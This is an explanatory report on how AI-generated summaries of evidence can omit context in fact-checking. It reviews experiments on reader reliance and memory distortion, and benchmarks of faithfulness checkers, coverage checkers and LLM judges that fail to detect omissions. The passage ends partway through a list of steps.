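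Most workers read very little of the evidence. In both groups, about 85% opened exactly one link per statement, and about the same share never went past the first result. The experiment therefore mostly compared one web page with a summary of that page. It provides little evidence about condensing a whole set of sources, where a summary can omit a second study entirely. Nobody measured how much of a long page the workers read, either. Workers who read only the first few paragraphs would also have missed context, and they probably selected what to read less carefully than Llama selected what to summarise.

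### Agreement between workers

Workers agreed with one another more when they read summaries. Roitero and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was significantly higher with summaries overall, and higher for every PolitiFact rating except "Pants on Fire". The researchers suggest that condensed text focuses attention and leaves less room for different interpretations.

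Agreement among people who read the same summary can be misleading if the summary is wrong or incomplete. In the earlier example of the invented stroke drug, five people who each read parts of the full evidence might come across different findings and disagree about the claim. If all five read a summary containing only the trial in which strokes fell by half, they would probably all rate the claim "True", and a majority vote would not correct the mistake.

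The published errors allow a partial check. For a given statement, the variance of the workers' ratings equals the average squared error of individual workers minus the squared error of their average rating.

| Evidence | Squared error, individual workers | Squared error, average of five | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | 3.06 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Summaries | 3.27 | 1.77 | 1.50 |

The calculation is exact only if the researchers did not round the average ratings. By this measure, the workers' ratings were no closer together with summaries. Alpha compares disagreement about each statement with the variation across all the ratings, so it could still have risen if, for example, workers with summaries used more of the scale. The error that remained after averaging was also slightly larger with summaries. These differences are too small to show that summaries caused shared mistakes, but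 they give no reason to treat the higher agreement as a sign of better judgement.

The middle ratings would be the best place to look for lost context, because they depend on what a statement leaves out, but the paper's breakdown by rating has errors in those categories. For "Mostly True" statements, the number of correct judgements falls from 51 with whole pages to 40 with summaries, yet the percentages printed beside them are 50.0% and 50.6%, which show no loss. The counts may be wrong too, since the correct judgements with whole pages add up to 197 across the six ratings, while the stated total is 187. The figures for the two ends of the scale are consistent and show little difference between the groups. Workers were right about 24% and 26% of the time on "Pants on Fire" statements, and 35% and 36% of the time on "True" ones.

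The paper's sample summary shows the kind of detail a summary can lose. The statement was that opposition to a *fully* elected school board in Chicago is in the "super minority". The source article opens with two competing proposals, one for a fully elected board and one for a hybrid in which the mayor would still appoint most members. The printed extract of the summary reports overwhelming support for an elected board and doesn't mention the hybrid, though the unprinted part may. A worker who didn't know about the hybrid would have no reason to ask whether supporters of an elected board wanted a fully elected one.

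Roitero and colleagues acknowledge that automatic summaries may omit critical nuances and affect judgements in complex cases. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that summaries save some time without a large average loss of accuracy when paid workers open one source and choose among six ratings. Professional fact-checkers read far more carefully, so a poor summary could reduce their accuracy more.

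### When people open the evidence

An omission in a summary does less harm if readers check the sources, but in earlier experiments people rarely clicked links to external sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links, and one in which the rate was about 7% for health questions.

In their own experiment, they showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with a verdict from a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the model's certainty as a percentage. They made checking easier by putting two evidence documents in the same window, hidden until the participant clicked on them. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong.

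This time, 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. However, a short explanation of the verdict made a difference. One group saw an explanation of why the model reached its verdict, another saw reasons for its certainty or uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Opened every document | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
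|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The explanations quoted or paraphrased parts of the evidence, so they worked somewhat like claim-focused summaries, and several participants described them as useful summaries. Participants who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence documents. They were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict, perhaps because many still read one of the documents, or because the explanations gave them specific passages to check. Still, participants in each of the three groups used about a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click.

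What participants learned about a claim could depend on which explanation they read. One claim, taken from a cropped quotation, was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The full quotation says this may be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the verdict included this qualifier, but the explanation of the uncertainty left it out. The latter listed phrases in the evidence that matched or contradicted the claim, and it counted part of a headline *denying* the claim as agreement because the words were similar. A participant who read only that explanation would have learned that the evidence rejected the claim, but not that the answer depends on the site.

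Several features of the experiment probably encouraged people to check the evidence. There were only two documents per claim, participants knew their task was to assess the system, and they could read the evidence without leaving the page. Warren and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking may have felt more important than the question-answering tasks in earlier studies. In Roitero and colleagues' study, workers had ten or more links per statement and mostly opened one. People seem willing to check a small amount of evidence that is easy to reach, but a web search returns dozens of documents.

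Even a careful reader can't find what condensation removed if the system displays only the condensed versions of its documents.

Readers also need to know where the evidence came from. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names to avoid bias and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its format, language and use of statistics. Some found text with numbers more credible even though they didn't know who had produced them. A summary that keeps a striking figure but drops its source could therefore seem more reliable than the original document.

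### What people say about their reliance

Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Those who trusted the system more tended to report using the explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29). If the same pattern holds for summaries, people who are more likely to accept an incomplete summary would also tend to be less likely to check the original evidence.

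People don't always know what influenced them, so their own reports of how they used evidence need careful treatment. In the experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most expressed scepticism about the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. In Roitero and colleagues' study, most workers in both groups called the evidence very or extremely useful and said they had based their judgement fully on it. These answers have the same problem, because a worker can sincerely find a summary useful without knowing what it left out.

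This also limits how much a warning label such as "AI-generated summary" can help. Such labels are meant to make readers more sceptical, but these participants were already sceptical and the summaries still influenced them.

### Summaries and memory

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) uses video to measure what AI summaries leave out and how a wrong summary affects someone who saw the original. The study does not involve fact-checking, but it is relevant to whether reviewers who have already read the sources are protected against a bad summary.

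One study used two animated clips of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and write at least 300 words. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the study, 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and 60% of the summaries added things not in the video, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians.

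Lack of space can't explain these omissions, because 300 words is plenty for a 25-second clip. The models may not have recognised the collision at all. A model summarising a video must first identify what happened, whereas an article already states it in text. The omission rate therefore doesn't apply to written evidence, and a test of two clips, two models and one prompt is too small to give a reliable rate for video either. The omissions do show that a long, detailed summary can miss the main event.

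In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, and then took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The important question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. On this question, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with only 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, which is slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% on whether the scene took place by day or at night, so participants had not simply forgotten the video.

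Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the effect was the same whether the researchers told participants that an AI or a person had written the summary. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference.

The gap of 39 points probably overstates the harm from a wrong summary. The comparison group had just read the right answer, so the gap combines the help from an accurate summary with the damage from a misleading one. The timing also favoured a large effect, because Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary immediately before the test. SmarterArticles recounts similar experiments from 1978, in which the psychologists Loftus, Miller and Burns used slides of an accident and found that misleading information did more damage just before a memory test than just after the event. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants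 may also have forgotten the sign and picked the one they had just read about. The summary would then have filled in a missing memory rather than changed an existing one, though the effect on a fact-checker's verdict would be the same.

A more important limit is that the memory experiment tested distortion rather than omission. The researchers edited the AI summaries to swap the signs, but did not test summaries that left out the sign or the collision, as the models' own summaries usually did. Someone who had watched the car hit the pedestrian might well notice that the summary never mentions it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) has the same limit. The study prompted a deliberately unreliable assistant to change numbers, dates and names, reverse causes and effects, and never hedge, so the assistant also misled people mainly with false details.

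The finding that summaries can distort people's memory of evidence matters more for reviewers than for most readers of a fact-check, who have never seen the evidence. A reviewer may read the documents one day and approve the system's verdict the next, with only the summary to hand. If the summary says that a trial covered all adults when it covered only those over 65, the reviewer may remember it that way too, so reopening the trial report is safer than relying on memory.

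## Checking a summary against its source for accuracy and coverage

Rereading every source would use up the time that summaries save, so developers have built software to compare summaries with their sources. The software can measure faithfulness by checking whether the source supports each statement in the summary, or coverage by checking whether the summary includes the needed points from the source.

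### Why a faithfulness check can't detect an omission

Suppose a summary makes $n$ statements and the source supports $k$ of them. Deleting one supported statement changes faithfulness as follows:

$$\frac{k}{n} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

If the source supports every statement in the summary ($k = n$), deleting one leaves the score at 1. If the summary contains an unsupported statement, deleting a supported one lowers the score slightly, for example from 9/10 to 8/9, but by the same amount whether the deleted statement was trivial or decisive. The number of unsupported statements, $n - k$, stays the same in both cases, so the check flags nothing new.

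Now suppose the verdict needs $m$ propositions and the summary preserves $c$ of them. Deleting the only statement that conveys one of these changes coverage as follows:

$$\frac{c}{m} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{c-1}{m}$$

Deleting a statement from a summary does not change the denominator in a coverage check, because the denominator comes from the source. In a faithfulness check, the deleted statement is removed from both the numerator and the denominator.

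Coverage has the opposite weakness because it never falls when a summary adds invented text. A copy of the whole source gets a perfect score for both accuracy and coverage, so the scores mean little without the compression rate.

This argument applies only to deleting whole statements, because a faithfulness check may catch a sentence that has lost its qualifier.

### Entailment scorers

For example, AlignScore, an entailment scorer released in 2023, takes a source and a summary and outputs a number from 0 to 1.

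1. The program splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences.
2. A small language model scores how well each chunk supports each sentence.
3. The program keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these over the summary.

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i A(\text{chunk}_i, \text{sentence}_j)$$

Here $A$ is the model's score for one pair. Because the program keeps only the maximum, one supporting chunk is enough for a high score, and a chunk that contradicts the sentence has no effect. If one chunk reports the trial in which the invented drug halved strokes and another reports the trial that found no difference, a summary that mentions only the first trial still gets a full score.

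The small model runs once for each pair of summary sentence and source chunk, so checking five sentences against twenty chunks takes 100 passes. Errors typically come from wording. For example, a checker that relies on shared words may reject "water boils at 100°C" when the source gives the temperature as 212°F.

Wizwand's *Factuality Evaluation on AggreFact-XSum FTS*, a table of published results, lists AlignScore at 80.2% balanced accuracy on a set of news summaries in March 2024. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

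Newer checkers are compared on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 data sets. It tests whether evidence documents support a statement, according to its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, so it measures only the faithfulness direction. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare their company's checker with the leaders as of November 2026. The other four systems in the next table are "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give a probability instead of writing text.

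| Checker | Average of 11 data sets | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% |

AggreFact-CNN is the closest of these datasets to evidence condensation because it pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. The best single models do much worse on it than they do on average. GauntletScore does better on it by checking the parts of a claim with two fast models and adding a third unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. However, AggreFact-CNN has only 558 claims, and GauntletScore's advantage disappears in the overall average, where it is statistically tied with nimble-v4-max.

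Faithfulness checks are still necessary because language models sometimes add unsupported content to summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tracks how often this happens. In October 2026, the rates for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

Balanced accuracy can hide which errors a checker makes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims.

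| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra at low effort have statistically indistinguishable accuracies, but Jev accepted about 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. In a fact-checking system, each accepted claim would be an invented or distorted statement that reaches the reader model. GPT-6 Astra at low effort costs 187 times as much as Jev but provides no added protection against omissions.

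### Question-based checks

QAGS (2020) also takes a source and a summary and returns a score, but it gets there by asking questions.

1. The program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes a question that each one answers.
2. A second model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The program compares the two answers by the words they share and averages the results.

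Every question comes from the summary, so QAGS can't ask about anything the summary omits. QuestEval (2021) adds questions written from the source and tests whether the summary answers them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_q w(q)\,a(q)}{\sum_q w(q)}$$

Here $a(q)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the summary answers question $q$, and $w(q)$ is the question's importance. If a summary of the stroke trials omits the side effects, it can't answer "How many treated patients had serious bleeding?", and recall falls. Chen and colleagues' test with yes/no questions used the same idea, but with crowd workers instead of an answering model.

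QuestEval learned its weighting from human-written news summaries, counting a question as important if such a summary answered it. The weights therefore reflect what matters to news readers, which may differ from what matters for checking a particular claim. For example, the age limit in a drug trial might get a low weight in a news story but still decide the verdict.

Another problem is that the program uses names and noun phrases as answers, which lead to questions about who, what and how many. A hedge such as "may" is neither a name nor a noun phrase, so the program is unlikely to generate a question about how certain a finding is. The answering model can also make mistakes, and the same answer in different words ("half" and "50%") may count as a mismatch.

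The amount of computation grows with the number of questions. QAGS uses one model call to write each question and two to answer it. QuestEval also asks questions generated from the source, which is usually much longer than the summary.

These tools now matter mainly for their method. QuestEval scored 61.6% on the 2024 list where AlignScore scored 80.2%, according to Wizwand. That benchmark tests only whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources, so the low score doesn't show how well QuestEval measures coverage. In November 2026, none of the six highest published averages on LLM-AggreFact came from a tool of this kind.

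### Proposition matching

A third approach splits one text into propositions and checks each against the other text. It produces a score and a list of the propositions that failed, which is more useful to a reviewer than a score alone.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes three methods that check whether a generated text is supported. FActScore extracts statements that each contain one piece of information, but its extraction method is specific to biographies. SAFE works on other subjects. It rewrites vague references, then discards statements it classifies as irrelevant. The developers of VERISCORE, the third method, argue that this filter also discards many checkable statements.

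Matching in the other direction, from the source's propositions to the summary, measures coverage. The all-proposition recall used by Man and colleagues is a strict version that gives no credit if any proposition is missing. A relevance filter could do more harm in this direction, because the summary can omit any proposition the filter removes from the source's list and still score 100%.

Splitting can also separate a statement from its qualifiers. "The trial enrolled only patients over 65. Strokes fell by half" becomes two propositions, and a summary that keeps only the second gets credit for the result even though it omits the age limit. Many systems rewrite propositions so that each makes sense alone, but *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) notes that this resolves references such as "it" without specifying the population,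 time interval or measure. A coverage check would need to treat "strokes fell by half among patients over 65" as one proposition.

This method takes a lot of work because each proposition must be checked separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that in full claim verification, each part of a claim also needs its own search. It trains an eight-billion-parameter model to split claims and uses an existing checker to score the parts. Balanced accuracy averaged 71.4% across six test settings. The final score is the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, so one unsupported part lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, which is below the 0.5 threshold for "supported".

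### How fact-checking scores evidence

*Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) applies a version of proposition matching to fact-checking. It compares the evidence a system returns with reference evidence that human annotators collected for the same claim. A language model splits both into facts, roughly one per sentence, and checks each fact against the other set.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{system's facts that the reference supports}}{\text{all of the system's facts}}$$

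$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference facts that the system's evidence supports}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

Ev2R recall has the same form as coverage, with the annotators' evidence as the list of needed propositions. Precision resembles faithfulness, but a true and relevant fact lowers precision if the annotators didn't collect it. The full Ev2R score averages a combined precision and recall score with a trained classifier's confidence in the correct verdict given the system's evidence.

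The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored evidence only on recall, so that systems would not lose points for useful extra evidence (*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). They counted only the first ten question-answer pairs per claim, to avoid rewarding volume. A correct verdict earned credit only if recall was above 0.5. The winning system's average recall was 0.477.

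Evidence can meet a recall threshold of 0.5 while omitting a fact needed for the correct verdict. In one claim from the data set, a politician said that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The reference evidence gives total emissions for 2007, a lower total for 2017, and an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The correct verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". If each answer counts as one fact, a system that omits the 2018 rise still has a recall of 2/3, so its evidence counts as adequate even though it now points to "supported". The system would still get no credit for the claim, because its verdict would be wrong.

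Other competitions are more lenient. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.3 for claims that combine text and images, so well over half of the reference evidence can be missing.

Akhtar and colleagues removed a significant part of the evidence to test whether the score responds to omissions. Recall fell by 59.5% and precision by 21.2%. Under the earlier formula, precision can fall whenever some facts have no support in the reference. Replacing words with synonyms, which shouldn't affect the score, lowered recall by 11.3%. So if recall falls by about a tenth after abstractive summarization, the cause could be new wording rather than lost content.

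The automatic score correlates moderately with human ratings. In 2025, competition participants and two volunteers rated 198 sets of evidence for how much of the reference they covered. The correlation with these ratings was about 0.4, compared with almost zero for the previous year's word-matching score. In one case, evidence whose numbers contradicted the reference scored highly because the wording was similar.

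The reference is also incomplete, because adequate evidence often appears on several web pages and annotators record only some of it. In the same ratings, 79% of the evidence was mostly or very relevant to the claim, yet 41% covered little or none of the reference. Some of that evidence was probably deficient, and some supported the verdict with different information. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. Nigeria is seventh in the reference evidence and sixth in the system's evidence, so both refute the claim even though they don't match.

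Ev2R recall also does not distinguish evidence missed in the search from evidence lost in condensation. A developer could separate the two by scoring the full evidence set and the condensed version against the same reference and taking the difference. This difference would still be imprecise, since Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that a scoring model finds facts more easily in shorter text.

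### Whether the cited evidence entails the claim

A system can also reach the right verdict by citing evidence that doesn't establish it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measure how often "supported" verdicts have adequate evidence, using what they call the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP):

$$\text{WSP} = \frac{\text{"supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim}}{\text{all "supported" verdicts}}$$

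An NLI model tests whether the cited text entails the claim, and a verdict with no recoverable citation counts as a failure. The results can differ sharply from labelling accuracy. On one data set with evidence from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 67.4% of claims correctly, but its citations entailed only 29.7% of the claims it labelled "supported".

Some of the failures that Dey and Collomosse describe could easily arise when a system merges summaries. In "patchwork aggregation", each document supports one part of the claim, but the documents describe different events. One article might report that a drug halved strokes, and another might report that a trial of a different dose enrolled 5,000 patients. Together they appear to support the claim that the drug halved strokes in a trial of 5,000 people.

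To validate the measure, the researchers applied it to 2,036 "supported" verdicts on claims for which people had already selected the evidence. The NLI model's score separated justified verdicts from unjustified ones with an AUROC of 0.92. When the model classified the text as entailing the claim, it was correct 97.8% of the time, but it identified only 79% of the justified verdicts. Each claim came with a single clean sentence of evidence, so these figures may not hold for summaries of several documents.

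Dey and Collomosse also studied models that check a claim in parts. Their basic method looks for a passage that answers each of the questions who, what, when, where, why and how, and combines the results. This can reduce accuracy sharply, because a passage can match one part of the claim without supporting the whole. In the largest drop, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER fell 27.6 percentage points, from 88.7% to 61.1%.

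A repair called claim-conditioned re-scoring keeps the passages, asks the model whether any of the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim, and revises the verdict to match. It raised Gemma's accuracy on FEVER to 78.7%, recovering 17.6 of the 27.6 points lost to splitting. Over all ten comparisons in which splitting had lowered accuracy, it recovered 53.2% of the loss. The loss seems to come mainly from splitting claims into six fixed questions, because splitting them into ordinary propositions gave Gemma 93.3% on the same data, more than it scored without splitting.

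None of this detects a missing study. Dey and Collomosse use the category "undercutter" for cited text that supports the claim until a reader learns of an omitted condition or contrary finding, and they state that re-scoring doesn't solve this problem. A system could get a perfect WSP for the claim that the drug halves the risk by citing only the trial in which strokes fell from 4% to 2%. A system can also raise its WSP by rarely answering "supported", so the researchers also report accuracy.

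### Who decides what is needed

A coverage score is only as accurate as its list of needed propositions. People can write this list, as the AVeriTeC annotators in effect did. One annotator collected evidence and chose a verdict, and another tested the evidence by choosing a verdict from it alone. If the two disagreed, a second pair of annotators repeated the process. If that pair also disagreed, the organisers dropped the claim.

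This procedure tests whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict, not whether it is complete. If the first annotator missed the only study that found no benefit, the second would probably reach the same wrong verdict, and the claim would stay in the data set. Dropping claims on which annotators disagree may also remove some of those where context matters most. Because a new claim has no reference evidence, this kind of score is useful for comparing systems in advance but can't check a summary in use.

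Another option is to list every proposition in the source, which requires no judgement about relevance. But a summary a tenth as long as its source will usually omit most of the list, so the score would mostly measure length. Assigning weights, as QuestEval does, would avoid this, but choosing the weights again requires judging relevance.

The list could also come from the claim. Akhtar and colleagues tested a scorer that splits the claim into facts and checks whether the evidence supports or refutes each one. It needs no reference evidence, so it works on new claims. Its scores had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.30 with human coverage ratings, depending on the language model, compared with 0.22 to 0.34 for the reference-based method. Reference evidence therefore helped less than one might expect.

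However, a list drawn from the claim is a poor way to detect omissions. The claim "The drug halves the risk of stroke" contains one fact, which is addressed by the trial that found the halving. The list therefore leaves out the age limit, the second trial and the bleeding. A claim-focused summary tends to drop those same findings, and it would still pass the check.

TRACER, the half-truth detector by Tang and colleagues, partly avoids this by listing the assumptions behind a claim's implied conclusion. A developer could adapt that step to build a coverage list, provided the program works from the full evidence set. Many developers instead ask a language model what is missing, which leaves the model to determine which propositions are needed.

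### Sound statements that mislead

Even a summary that passes both checks can mislead readers. In their survey of 121 works, Kekatos and colleagues list this as one of the limits of formal methods, since a statement can follow logically from true evidence and still lead people to a false conclusion. They credit the argument to Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*.

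Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. In formal logic, "A" implies "A or B", so a program can correctly derive "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%". But people who read this usually infer that tariffs for the other countries might rise, which the evidence doesn't support. The fact also implies "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", but people infer from this that the tariffs might not go up.

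The second example closely resembles an added hedge in a summary. An entailment check would accept the hedge, although it makes a settled fact sound uncertain. Order and proximity can also mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that when people read that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, they assume the fight came first and probably contributed to the decision. A summariser can create the same kind of impression by deleting the text between two true sentences. For example, "The city banned plastic bags. Emergency-room visits rose" suggests that the ban caused the rise, even if the source had a paragraph between the two sentences about a change in how hospitals record cases.

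Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the further conclusions people would probably draw from a statement. The system would check each conclusion against the evidence and lower the statement's score for every one it can't verify. They don't test the idea and acknowledge that the model might invent conclusions or choose irrelevant ones. Strict logic is also a poor test of the conclusions because many reasonable inferences would fail it.

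The proposal is attractive for condensed evidence because it could detect some omissions without a list of needed propositions. If a summary reports only the successful stroke trial, many readers would conclude that the drug works for patients in general. An ordinary faithfulness check could compare that conclusion with the full source and find that the trial covered only patients over 65 with high blood pressure.

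## Asking a language model what is missing

The simplest way to look for an omission is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask what the summary leaves out. This requires no reference evidence or ready-made list of propositions. In published tests, however, models have been much worse at finding missing text than at finding text that shouldn't be there.

### Finding deleted lines

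In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify what is missing from a text. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), then gave a model both versions and asked it to list exactly the deleted lines. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, well within every model's limit, and a simple line-by-line comparison program could do the task.

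The next table gives F1 scores for some of the 14 models. A model's score drops when it misses a deleted line or lists one that was still there.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
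| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

The researchers also inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and pull requests instead of deleting anything. Three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the pull requests. With deletions, the same three scored between 29.0 and 73.5. The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect, because a line from a novel is easy to spot in a code change even without the original.

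Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of its input to one another. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position in the text for the model to attend to. To test this explanation, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. Nobody could add such markers to a real summary without already knowing what was left out.

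Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for evidence summaries because losing a single condition can change the verdict.

Few newer scores are available. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 14 models, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models have improved greatly since then, so the original scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models can detect deleted lines.

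A perfect score on AbsenceBench wouldn't show that a model can detect important omissions in summaries. In the benchmark, the model must identify every missing line, and the remaining lines are unchanged. A summary rewords what it keeps and leaves out most of the source on purpose, so the model also has to judge which of the missing statements matter.

The same weakness appears when models review answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers. Models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

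### Judges of clinical notes

The most thorough test of omission detection in summaries comes from medicine, where software called an AI scribe drafts the doctor's note from a recorded consultation. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read the transcript and the note and flag problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well such judges detect omissions.

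The researchers needed notes with exactly one known error. They could not use clinicians' existing notes as the standard, because all 98 that they checked differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had three more model calls audit the list, and used it to repair the note. They then made copies of the repaired notes with a single error in each. This produced 500 pairs, of which 495 went into the main evaluation. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 of these pairs and had an added or altered statement in the other 202.

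Removing every trace of a fact was difficult. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the removal attempts failed the researchers' checks.

Each judge scored the two notes of each pair separately. Its paired score is the share of pairs in which it gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare a note with, so the researchers also measured how often each judge flagged notes with omissions and how often it flagged clean ones.

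They built eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, in which case the program combined the answers. The table shows four of the eight judges.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
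|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight judges, paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the judges were not prompted to look for omissions, so their low scores are expected. The other four were, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions but also about a third of the clean ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of an omission.

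### Changing the prompt

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges without changing the basic question. One judge, which their company used in production, had a line in its prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, the best result of any rewording, and the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes both before and after the change. Asking eight times instead of once raised the paired score on omissions by 0.036 on average.

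They also applied GEPA to the best of the eight judges. GEPA is a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a language model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. It found a prompt that seemed better on the notes used for the search but gained only 0.004 on notes held back for the final test.

An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt instructing the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check them one by one. At first it did no better than the other prompts, because the judges had to answer without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens. Once the judges had room to reason, the same prompt became one of the study's two working detectors.

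The ordinary prompts are therefore known to have failed only with one family of GPT models, mostly running without reasoning. A Gemini model given a plain prompt to score support and completeness detected about 20% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. The Gemini model reasoned before answering, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both. It still found added and altered content far more easily than omissions, with paired scores of 0.96 and 0.68 respectively.

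### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The repair replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues' full version works in four steps.

1. A model reads the source, without the summary, and lists the important facts. The transcripts yielded about 39 each.
2. Another model drops facts that are duplicates or lack support in the source, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
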